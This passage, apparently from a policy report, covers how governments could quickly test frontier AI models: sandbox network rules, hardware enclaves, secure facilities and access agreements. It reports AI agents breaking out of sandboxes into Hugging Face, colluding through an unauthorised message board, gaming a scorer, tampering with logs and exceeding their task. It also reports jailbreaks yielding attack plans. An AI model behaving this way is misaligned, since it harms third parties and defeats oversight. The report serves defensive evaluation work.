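UK AISI had a sensible reason to allow internet access. Real attackers download tools and look things up, and a model that cannot do so may score below its true ability.

Models can score high on a closed network. Two models completed Zero Energy in every finished run with the internet off. But if a model scores low there, the report to ministers should mention the missing connection as a possible reason.

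The team can narrow this gap by copying the tools and reference material a task needs into the sandbox beforehand. OpenAI's accident shows that the source of these copies matters. A shared download service with its own internet connection brings back the risk the closed network was meant to remove, and it gives agents in separate runs a place to leave messages for each other. Each run should have its own copy, with no connection to anything outside.

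Some tasks will still need a real website. Hawk's strict level can limit a sandbox to a list of named sites, and by default the sandbox can mostly only read from them. METR points out that even a request to read a page can send information out, so a short list of allowed sites reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

OpenAI's investigation suggests that ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could be another protection, reducing the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. A government could use these settings to test the public product, but those settings may hide abilities the team is trying to measure.

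### Settings to approve before the emergency

In an emergency, a team under pressure may accept whatever network settings get the test running. The toolkit's guidance helps senior officials and technical leads to choose protections case by case, but a surge team may not have time to discuss every test separately. It would be safer for the officials and leads to agree on standard settings for the common kinds of test in advance. They could approve something like this:

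| Kind of test | Sandbox | Network | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions without tools | None needed | None | Standing approval |
| Programming and science tasks | Hardened container | Closed | Standing approval |
| Simulated company networks | Virtual machines | Only between machines in the same run | Standing approval, with live monitoring |
| Any task that needs the internet | Virtual machine | Named sites only | A senior official approves each test |

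UK AISI has made a similar change, and its staff must now justify internet access in each case. The instructions to the model should also state accurately which systems it may attack. Anthropic thinks a clear statement would probably have kept its models off the internet. Instructions alone are not enough, since some of OpenAI's agents noted that their actions might be outside the task but went ahead.

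**Someone must have the authority to stop a run at any hour.** A two-day test needs six eight-hour shifts, and the person on duty should not have to wake a senior official for permission. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity is false. It has also clarified who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. A surge team could let anyone on duty stop a run but require the named official to approve the restart.

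Stopping a median GPT-6.2 Astra run by mistake wastes at most $168 and about 15 hours, and the other runs can continue, whereas an accident can end the whole evaluation. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and UK AISI paused its riskiest ones. A surge team in that position would have no new findings on hacking to give ministers until it had fixed its controls.

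**Live monitoring has to cover the test itself.** UK AISI's general security system detected unusual traffic leaving a machine, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. By then, the unauthorised activity had been going on for three days. OpenAI had software that read its models' reasoning during many training runs, but had not switched it on for the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident.

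Inspect can also hold a command until a person approves it. If 400 runs each issue 1,000 commands and each check takes ten seconds, checking them all would take more than 1,100 hours. The team can instead let ordinary commands through and require approval only for risky ones, such as any attempt to connect to a new outside address. Software can block those immediately and alert the person on duty, which is quicker than waiting for someone to read the transcript.

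**The team needs a way to warn outsiders.** Anthropic identified its three incidents on Friday 24 July and tried to notify the organisations the following Monday, but it had still not reached one of them when it published its account on 30 July. The other two had not noticed the intrusion, so they could not have begun to protect themselves earlier. UK AISI had to work with GitHub, the code-sharing platform its agents had used, to remove what the agents had left there and inform the users they had approached.

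A government can prepare a list of contacts at the security teams of the large code-sharing and cloud platforms, the national cyber agency and the model's developer. Lawyers can also approve a short warning in advance, with blanks for the time, the affected system and what the agent did. The person on duty should be allowed to send it the same day, even at weekends and before the team knows exactly what happened.

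## Preparing secure facilities for secret tests and model weights

Whoever runs the computers hosting a model can usually read the questions testers send it. This does no harm for most of a surge team's questions. But a specialist testing whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon may have to ask about classified facts, and a government will not send those to a company as readable text. The model's replies need the same protection, because a correct answer to a classified question can itself be classified.

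Secrecy also keeps a test valid. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a developer who knows a test could train its model to underperform on it or to behave safely only during it. Test material can also enter training data by accident. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite earlier research that found strong evidence of such contamination in about half of 31 models, and they doubt that contracts and promises not to keep logs can rule it out.

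The developer also needs to keep its model weights secret, because they cost a great deal to produce and a thief could use them without the developer's filters. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) say in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that even the size of the weights can be sensitive. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unprotected frontier weights so that it could keep a test secret.

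### Four places to run a secret test

A government can choose from four arrangements. The set-up times below are rough estimates because little public data exists, and they assume that team members already hold security clearances.

| Arrangement | The government must trust | The developer must trust | What the team can test | Set-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers, over a connection | The developer not to keep or use the questions | The testers to respect the agreed limits | Anything unclassified, including long agent tasks | Days, with a signed agreement |
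| Guarded room at the developer | The developer's building and machines | The visiting testers | Classified questions, within the capacity of the machines there | Months, mostly for approval of the room |
| Weights on a classified government system | Its own staff and system | The government to guard the weights and delete them | Almost anything, including the model's internal workings | Weeks or months with a suitable site, 18 months or more without one |
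| Hardware enclave | The chip makers and whoever guards the machine | The same parties | So far, mainly sets of questions | Weeks or months for legal work and code review |

Connecting to the developer's servers is the fastest option and suits most of the work. A team can start unclassified tests this way on the first day, without waiting for a secure facility, and reserve the facility for the few questions that need it.

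Government testers would bring their questions to a guarded room at the developer's site and run them on a machine isolated from the company's other systems. The weights would never leave the building. Public examples of this arrangement are hard to find. Trask and colleagues mention that deep access tends to go to evaluators with close ties to a developer, such as its employees, but officials visiting with classified material would have a different relationship with the developer. The government would also need an approved room at each developer, and would have to remove or destroy any disk that had held its questions.

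Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first such use of a frontier model. The testers could use classified knowledge without revealing it to the company.

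After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that the company's staff could receive. A surge team will have to share its own secret findings with a developer within days, so it needs an official who can quickly approve an unclassified version. Otherwise the developer may be told that its model is dangerous but not how.

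There is also an unclassified example of bringing models to the test data. In August 2026 NIST launched a programme that lets developers try their models on hidden data in a closed testing environment, as Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*. The programme began with image analysis, so it is not ready-made for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge.

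### How a hardware enclave hides both secrets

A hardware enclave is a part of a computer that even the people running the machine should not be able to look into. Both sides load their secrets into it, and each gets back only what they have agreed to release. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. The enclave starts with encrypted memory. The processor creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave stores in memory. An administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. The graphics processors that run the model have a matching protected mode.
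2. The processor proves which software is running, a step known as attestation. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each layer of software as it loads. It signs the list with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. Each side includes a fresh random number in its request, so nobody can answer with an old report.
3. Each side compares the fingerprints with those of software it has examined or had an auditor examine. If one differs, it sends nothing.
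4. If they all match, the two sides send in the weights and the questions. The enclave has created a new pair of encryption keys at start-up and placed the public one in its signed report. Each side can therefore be sure that its encrypted connection ends inside this enclave and nowhere else.
5. Both sides approve the code before it runs. Either may black out parts that contain trade secrets, provided that software can confirm that the hidden parts use only permitted operations, none of which can send data out.
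6. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results to the agreed recipients and shuts down, which destroys the temporary key.

The last step is to choose which results to release. Releasing only a total score reveals very little about the tests or the model weights, but then the testers cannot read transcripts to find cheating or a broken tool. In a pilot by Trask and colleagues, the evaluators received the model's full answers in encrypted form and judged the answers themselves, while the developer saw neither the questions nor the answers.

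The developer may then worry that somebody could smuggle out its weights in the results. It cannot inspect transcripts full of classified questions, but it can insist on a limit to their total size. Suppose 400 runs each produce a million tokens of new text, at about four bytes per token. The transcripts would take up 1.6 GB. If the weights occupy 1.05 TB, a 2 GB limit would leave room for all the transcripts but for less than 0.2% of the weights.

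### What the pilots have shown

CAISI began work in this area on 27 March 2026, when it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source software for computing on data that several organisations hold but do not want to share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to study evaluations in which the data, the model or the test must stay confidential, for reasons that include national security. CAISI and OpenMined would use PySyft, an OpenMined program that manages the submission and approval of code. The announcement reported no tests or results, so it is not yet evidence of a working system.

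OpenMined had already run a trial with a government tester in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how UK AISI and Anthropic used PySyft and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's secret questions. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The human steps took the other 96%, and they would surely have taken longer if lawyers had been reviewing real secrets.

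*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that involved real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions about content harmful in the Singaporean context. A government body has now tested a company's private model without showing the company the questions, although neither the model nor the questions were of the kind that would cause a national emergency.

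The pilot ran on a single H100 with 80 GB of memory. Google did not give the model's size, but if all its weights were stored on that chip, they took up less than 8% of the 1.05 TB in the example above. The largest model in a published trial of this kind is GLM-5.1, with about 744 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran it in a hardware enclave on eight NVIDIA H200s.

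| Trial | Model and hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 on an H100 | Not measured |
| AVERI and Singapore, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on one H100 | Not measured |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1 on eight H200s | 6.7% in normal use, 33.4% when recording the model's internal activity |
| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters, on B200s | About 1.5% on four, about 3% on eight |

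Both sets of measurements come from companies that work on this technology. McCann-Sayles and Verma reported Pour Demain's results for Tinfoil, whose platform Pour Demain used, and the B200 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), written at Confidential.ai. The two accounts agree on the cause of the delay. The graphics processors calculate at almost full speed, but every instruction from the main processor has to cross an encrypted link. In a synthetic test, Asad and Grunseid found that sending about 181 instructions separately took 2.4 times as long with protection on. When they recorded the sequence and sent it as one instruction, protection added 4% to the time.

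Tools that record a model's internal activity prevent this bundling, which explains most of Pour Demain's larger figure. Poor configuration can have a similar effect. Asad and Grunseid measured slowdowns of 30 to 40% with standard software settings. If it applied to an entire 42.6-hour run, a 3% slowdown would add just over an hour, and a 35% slowdown would add about 15 hours. A team should therefore tune the system well before an emergency.

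None of these trials ran long agent tasks, which ministers often care about most. In a task on a simulated company network, the harness and the sandbox must exchange thousands of messages with the model, so they have to be inside the protected area or have their own encrypted connection to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the gap between the secure testing systems that are possible and those that anyone has built as one of the main challenges in this field.

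### Where the protection can fail

Attackers with physical access to a machine can break its memory encryption. In 2025 researchers published two such attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which use a small device placed between a memory module and its slot. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext if the key is unchanged. The attacks exploit this repetition. On Intel's processors, an attacker can also extract the key that signs attestation reports and then forge them. Fixing this requires new hardware, which Sakurai does not expect soon, and Intel (2025) considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its protection.

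Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the secret behind the signing keys of AMD's older-generation EPYC Milan processors. A government can avoid using those processors, but others may have similar unpublished flaws.

Experts disagree about how much this matters. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the underlying hardware technology as ready for production and identifies the evaluation software as the missing part. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), accepts the technology as a useful extra layer of protection but warns that it lacks security certifications and is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted attacks. ANSSI's warning is more relevant to a surge team, since foreign intelligence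 services would have good reason to target both the model weights and the test questions.

The choice of host therefore matters a great deal, because whether the developer or the government hosts the enclave, the other must trust it not to tamper with the machine. In the 2026 pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that signed and checked the attestation report. Some of Google's code was also too difficult to rewrite in a form that AVERI could inspect. AVERI knowingly accepted these conditions, which was reasonable for a pilot, but a government with classified questions should probably refuse them.

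Sakurai proposes a partial remedy in which the organisation that guards a set of machines signs a certificate for each processor's unique number. Anyone checking an attestation report can then confirm that the processor belongs to that organisation, so an attacker could no longer pass off a machine in a private workshop as one in a guarded data centre. The check adds only about five milliseconds. It does not protect against an attacker inside the data centre, so it helps only when both sides trust the host.

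### How much memory the model needs

A site that holds the weights needs enough graphics memory to run the model, whether or not the government uses a hardware enclave. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters stored at one byte each needs 1.05 TB for the weights alone. A standard machine with eight H200s, each with 141 GB, has 1.128 TB, which leaves only 78 GB free.

That remainder has to hold the model's working memory, which grows with the length of each conversation. The amount per token differs widely between models. If a model uses 100 KB per token, one conversation of 200,000 tokens needs 20 GB.

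| Hardware | Total memory | Left after loading the weights | Long conversations at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H200s | 1.13 TB | 0.08 TB | 3 |
| Sixteen H200s | 2.26 TB | 1.21 TB | 60 |
| Eight B200s, 183 GB usable each | 1.46 TB | 0.41 TB | 20 |

With eight H200s, a team could run only three long tasks at a time, so a government that uses H200s should plan for sixteen. Two sets of sixteen would have enough memory for about 120 long tasks, close to the 130 simultaneous runs that the two-day test in the earlier example needed, though the processors might still generate text too slowly. If the developer stores each parameter in two bytes, the weights take up 2.1 TB, and a set of sixteen has room for only seven long tasks.

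Sixteen H200s are usually split across two machines, which is a difficulty for hardware enclaves because the connection between the machines must also be protected. Asad and Grunseid did not measure protected connections between machines, and Trask and colleagues list larger clusters as their next goal. A government that wants an enclave for a model of this size would do better to buy a single machine with eight B200s. That machine would run fewer tasks at once, but it would not need a protected connection to another machine, which is the least tested part of the technology.

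The team may also need computing capacity for other models. If a second model grades the answers, it has to run inside the same facility, because a closed system cannot send classified text to an outside service. An older model used for comparison can run on the same processors at a different time, but someone has to bring its weights into the facility too.

### Where the government could find the space

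American agencies have very little classified computing of this type. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, gives the example of US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East. In 2025 the command obtained 28 H100s for classified work, and its chief data officer said he knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with so much computing power on classified networks. At 80 GB each, those processors have 2.24 TB of memory in total, about the same as the sixteen H200s in the table. Hosting one large model for a surge team could have used the entire system.

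Mahmood proposes that Congress direct the Energy and Defense Departments to build or convert data centres with the equivalent of at least 100,000 H100s, secure enough for the most restricted intelligence. Private cloud companies would share the work and the cost. He thinks this could take as little as 18 months. The proposal is meant for everyday use of AI across the security agencies. A surge team needs only a tiny fraction of that capacity, but it could not wait 18 months, and even a huge shared centre would be useless in an emergency if other agencies were using all of its capacity. A government that builds one should reserve a few dozen processors for evaluations, or give the surge team the right to displace other work within hours.

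Federally funded research and development centres, which are independent organisations that work mainly for a government sponsor, may offer a quicker route. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of them as independent assessors of the classified benchmarking ordered by Executive Order 14409. Its candidates include centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and defence contracts, and they do not depend on money from AI developers.

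The federation wants the centres mainly as a check on the National Security Agency, whose director both sets the standard for dangerous models and decides which models meet it. Their buildings would be just as useful to a surge team. Converting an approved room should take much less time than constructing a data centre, but the government would still have to install graphics processors and enough power and cooling to run them. It should also ask each centre how many processors it already has in classified rooms, since ordinary office computers cannot run a frontier model.

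### Getting approval and bringing software in

A security official must accredit a room before anyone may use it for classified work, by confirming that its locks, alarms, walls and cabling meet the rules. The computer system needs separate approval. Agencies publish little about how long these approvals take for AI testing, and the 60 days in the worked example could well be too short for a new site.

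A new model can restart the approval process because it changes what runs on the system. The official could instead approve a standard method in advance that specifies which machines may receive a model, who scans the files, how staff isolate the machine and when they wipe it. Loading the next model would then count as routine, though someone would still need to examine any unusual software that came with it.

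Copying the files is quick by comparison. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, 1.05 TB takes about 14 minutes at full speed. Where the rules forbid a connection, a courier can bring encrypted disks, which take 35 minutes to read at 500 MB per second. The developer can send the decryption key separately once the machine is ready, so that anyone who steals the disks in transit can't read them.

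Along with the weights, the developer has to supply its inference software, the programs that load the weights and produce replies, in a version that works on the facility's processors. This can be a serious obstacle for a company that normally uses other chips. Developers and governments should agree on a suitable version beforehand and test it with an older model. The facility should also give its testing tools one standard connection to whatever model is present. Scientific American describes rewiring everything built around Claude as the hardest part of removing it from Pentagon systems.

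Updates are a constant problem on a closed network because the Inspect framework changes often and each new file must go through the same scanning and approval as any other import. The facility could import a tested set of updates once a month, covering the framework, the tests, the graphics drivers and every smaller program they depend on. Staff should assemble the set on a connected copy of the system and run it there first, since a single missing file may mean repeating the import process. A new model may still require newer software than the last monthly set contains, so the team also needs a fast route for urgent imports.

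### Does another copy make theft more likely?

Developers have good reason to object that each new copy of the weights gives thieves another target. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* makes a similar point about the national laboratories, where frontier AI makes theft more serious and sensitive data moves between organisations with uneven security.

The added risk depends on how well the government guards the copy and how long it keeps it. Suppose a developer stores the weights at five sites, and each has an independent 2% chance of having them stolen in a year. The chance of at least one theft is 9.6%. A sixth site with the same security raises this to 11.4% if it keeps the weights all year, but only to about 9.8% if it deletes them after 30 days. If the sixth site is much weaker, with a 20% annual risk, keeping the weights there for 30 days raises the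 total to about 11.2%, almost as much as keeping them for a year at a site as secure as the other five.

Governments cannot assume that their classified systems are secure. The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* quotes Senator Mark Warner, who said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. This is a second-hand account of a controlled exercise, and TNW (2026) notes that little of it is verifiable beyond the fact that a powerful model quickly found weaknesses in hard targets. The test may also have given the model access to the networks, which an outside thief would first have to gain. Still, a developer could fairly ask to see what the government has repaired since.

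The same episode is a reason to keep the model away from other secrets. If a surge team loaded a stronger model onto an existing intelligence network, the model might be able to reach everything else there, much as OpenAI's agents took over a research cluster. The test machines should have their own network, with no other agency's data on it, even if the building already has a classified network with spare capacity.

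A government can further reduce the risk of theft by using a hardware enclave inside its own guarded site. The enclave would make it much harder for an administrator to copy the weights, and the guards would make it harder for an outsider to attach a device to the memory. Irregular notes that RAND, an American research organisation, strongly recommends this kind of hardware protection for models that need defending against states. The developer would still have to trust the government not to attack the machine itself, but could ask to send an engineer to seal the machine before the test and watch the staff wipe the disks afterwards.

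## Agreeing on model access in advance

A government team needs a developer's agreement to test the developer's models at a secure site or to use an unreleased model on the developer's own servers. Without an agreement, the team can still open an account and question the released models, as any customer can. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, did this in spring 2026.

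### Testing without an agreement

GAO tested four of the most widely used chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, without telling their developers. It randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four resisted at first, but the investigators got around the safeguards and obtained an attack plan from each in under 12 hours, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Experts GAO consulted confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect. GAO released the findings in November 2026 but withheld its prompts.

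GAO's work is another exception to the claim that experts without equipment achieve little. GAO needed only accounts, patience and a few specialists to check the answers. That was enough because it was asking whether someone could get past a public product's safeguards, and a single success shows that they can.

The tests support few other conclusions. GAO ran only one test on each chatbot, and MeriTalk (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that this was too few for statistical significance or for comparing the products. The investigators also assembled the plans partly from outside sources and their own experience. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) adds that some answers contained inaccurate maps, and that GAO considered a comparison with ordinary internet searches outside its scope. The results therefore don't show how much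 the chatbots added to what a determined person could have found without them.

The findings were also out of date when they appeared. Getting the four plans took less than 48 hours of testing in total, but the audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. The company replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on the newer model and reported more refusals, but GAO did not verify this.

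A team that relies on public accounts can also lose them. One company suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. A surge team should save every reply on its own computers as it arrives and keep spare accounts. It should also use several types of account, because SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that the paid American accounts in the test have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones.

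Covert tests through customer accounts remain useful after a government has signed access agreements, because a developer that knows which accounts belong to testers could give them a different service from the public's, deliberately or by accident. But customer accounts do not give access to a model before its release, when ministers have the most time to act on the results.

### What each kind of access shows

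An agreement can give a team much more than early use of the public product. The table lists the main kinds of access and what the team can learn from each.

| Access | What the team can conclude | What it still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Whether ordinary users can get past the safeguards | Which abilities the refusals hide |
| Early version | What the public product will probably do | The effect of changes before release |
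| Reduced safeguards | What the model can do for someone who defeats its safeguards | How hard the safeguards are to defeat |
| Reasoning text | Whether the model mentioned being tested, or planned to cheat | Anything the model did not write out |
| Fine-tuning | Whether a little extra training brings out more ability | What a much larger training effort would add |
| Weights | How the model works internally, and how it does on tests the developer never sees | How the developer's staff use it |
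| Logs of internal use | What the model has already done inside the company | What it would do in new conditions |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples. If a model fails a set of biology questions, then answers most of them after training on a few hundred similar ones that contain none of the answers, the knowledge was probably already in the model and the first score understated its ability. Fine-tuning also shows what customers could do with the model if the developer sold fine-tuning as a service, or what anyone could do with stolen weights.

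More access is not always more useful. A team can use logs to see what a model has already done but not to try anything new, and it cannot learn from the weights how the company uses the model. For most urgent questions about hacking or biology, a team would learn the most per day from a version of the model with reduced safeguards and visible reasoning text, running on the developer's servers. The team should ask explicitly for the full reasoning text, since developers often hide it from customers, partly to keep rivals from training their own models on it.

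Developers can also benefit from granting deeper access. CyberScoop reported that government testers found a way around Claude's safeguards so serious that Anthropic restructured the whole safeguard system instead of patching it. Anthropic said the work had taught it that deeper access could lead to more sophisticated discoveries. This is Anthropic's own account, but the scale of the repair suggests that the company took the finding seriously.

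### What logs added after the Hugging Face break-in

Logs matter most when a model has already done something alarming. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders work at its offices for a total of six days. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which are both AI safety research organisations (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

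*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the break-in was part of a much larger joint effort by the agents. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used a message board that nobody had authorised. Within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then spent several days working together to make the scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. An outside team running a new test on the same model might have missed this, because the behaviour depended on hundreds of agents finding each other's messages over several days.

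OpenAI redacted parts of the report. The investigators stated at the top that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is a good formula for any agreement, because readers who can't see the missing text still learn whether the investigators thought it mattered.

The choice of dates may have excluded more information than the redactions did. Greenblatt says OpenAI defined the period in scope for the incident as 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the web version of the report, gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. But Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, relays an account of a conference talk in which two OpenAI researchers traced the incident back to early May, when agents struggling with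 their tasks began leaving notes for each other. Neither period includes those first weeks, which are the most useful for learning why the behaviour started.

According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a full investigation should examine, among other things, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its causes. METR thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months, but that narrower ones could provide basic facts sooner. An access agreement should therefore let the investigators choose the dates and require the developer to preserve its logs from the moment it discovers an incident.

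Third-party evaluators already embedded in a company would have accounts and understand the logs when an emergency began. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. They could help a surge team only if their contracts allowed them to talk to the government. Their independence would depend on who chose them, who paid them, and whether the developer could dismiss them for an unwelcome finding.

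### What American developers have agreed to

CAISI, now called CAISSI, has the broadest set of access agreements in the United States. In May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers. A spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

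NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* only outlines the terms. The agreements cover tests before and after release, in which other agencies may take part, and support work in classified environments. NIST says they were written to be flexible enough for a rapid response. The announcement does not mention how quickly a developer must provide a model, how long the testers may keep it, or whether they may publish their findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

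An agreement also depends on the office that signed it. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that the centre has no permanent legal standing, and that a new director was pushed out after four days over his links to Anthropic. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer might share less if it thought its test results would go straight to political staff. It would be safer for the Commerce Department itself to sign, so that another reorganisation doesn't put the agreement in doubt.

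President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 created a separate route. Section 3, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in three steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of benchmarks for advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
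2. Developers may ask the government whether a model they are building is covered.
3. If it is, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they help the government to choose.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence for new models. The order's threshold covers only hacking ability, so a model with dangerous biological abilities but ordinary hacking skills would not qualify.

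An agreement needs a minimum period of access as well as a maximum. Because the order says "up to", a developer could comply by offering a single week. In the worked example, a prepared team needs 11 days from its first login to its report and an unprepared one needs 23, so neither would finish.

The second step also lets the developer control the timing. The NSA cannot benchmark an unreleased model until it has access, and under this order it gets access only if the developer comes forward. A developer that did not realise how capable its model had become, or preferred not to know, would never start the process.

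The White House finished the detailed framework in early August and presented it to leading AI companies, but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, 2026). Outsiders know about its contents only from unnamed sources. According to Nolan, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, though one person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, and several agencies would share the review.

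According to three people who spoke to Politico, the framework would exempt open models, whose developers publish the weights (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption would limit access less than it might seem, because a government can download an open model and test it without permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But it can start only once the model is public, and nobody can recall published weights if the results are bad. A surge team would therefore need its computers and tests ready on the day of release.

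The framework's secrecy has drawn objections. A coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some test details must stay classified but argues that there is no reason to hide the definitions and criteria. Outside experts on a surge team can't prepare for rules they have never read. The government could at least brief the members of a reserve corps beforehand.

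### What the European Union can demand

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models. The Commission can do so to check whether a developer is complying with the Act when the information already supplied is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from its scientific panel. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Each request must give reasons and a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

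| Arrangement | May the developer refuse? | Does it cover unreleased models? | How long does access last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | They are voluntary | Yes | Not announced |
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes | Yes, if the NSA counts them as covered | Up to 30 days |
| Article 92 | Only at the risk of a fine | Doubtful before they reach the EU market | The Act sets no fixed period |

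The "doubtful" entry in the last row marks a serious weakness for surge work, because the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers could argue over whether the Act covers a model that a company uses heavily inside the EU without selling it, but an emergency is a bad time to have that argument. The Commission also has to consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model, and a developer could challenge its decision in court. Article 92 is better suited to examining a model already on sale than to getting a first look within 48 hours.

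In an emergency, the Commission's power to compel model access may be useful mainly because it encourages developers to cooperate voluntarily. A developer has less to gain by refusing a voluntary request if it knows the Commission can eventually compel access. The Commission could use that leverage now to negotiate the practical details with each large developer.

### How the UK lost access for a time

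In September 2026, UK AISI lost some of its voluntary access to unreleased models when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, calls this the institute's second blow in a month. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on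 cybersecurity, and says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

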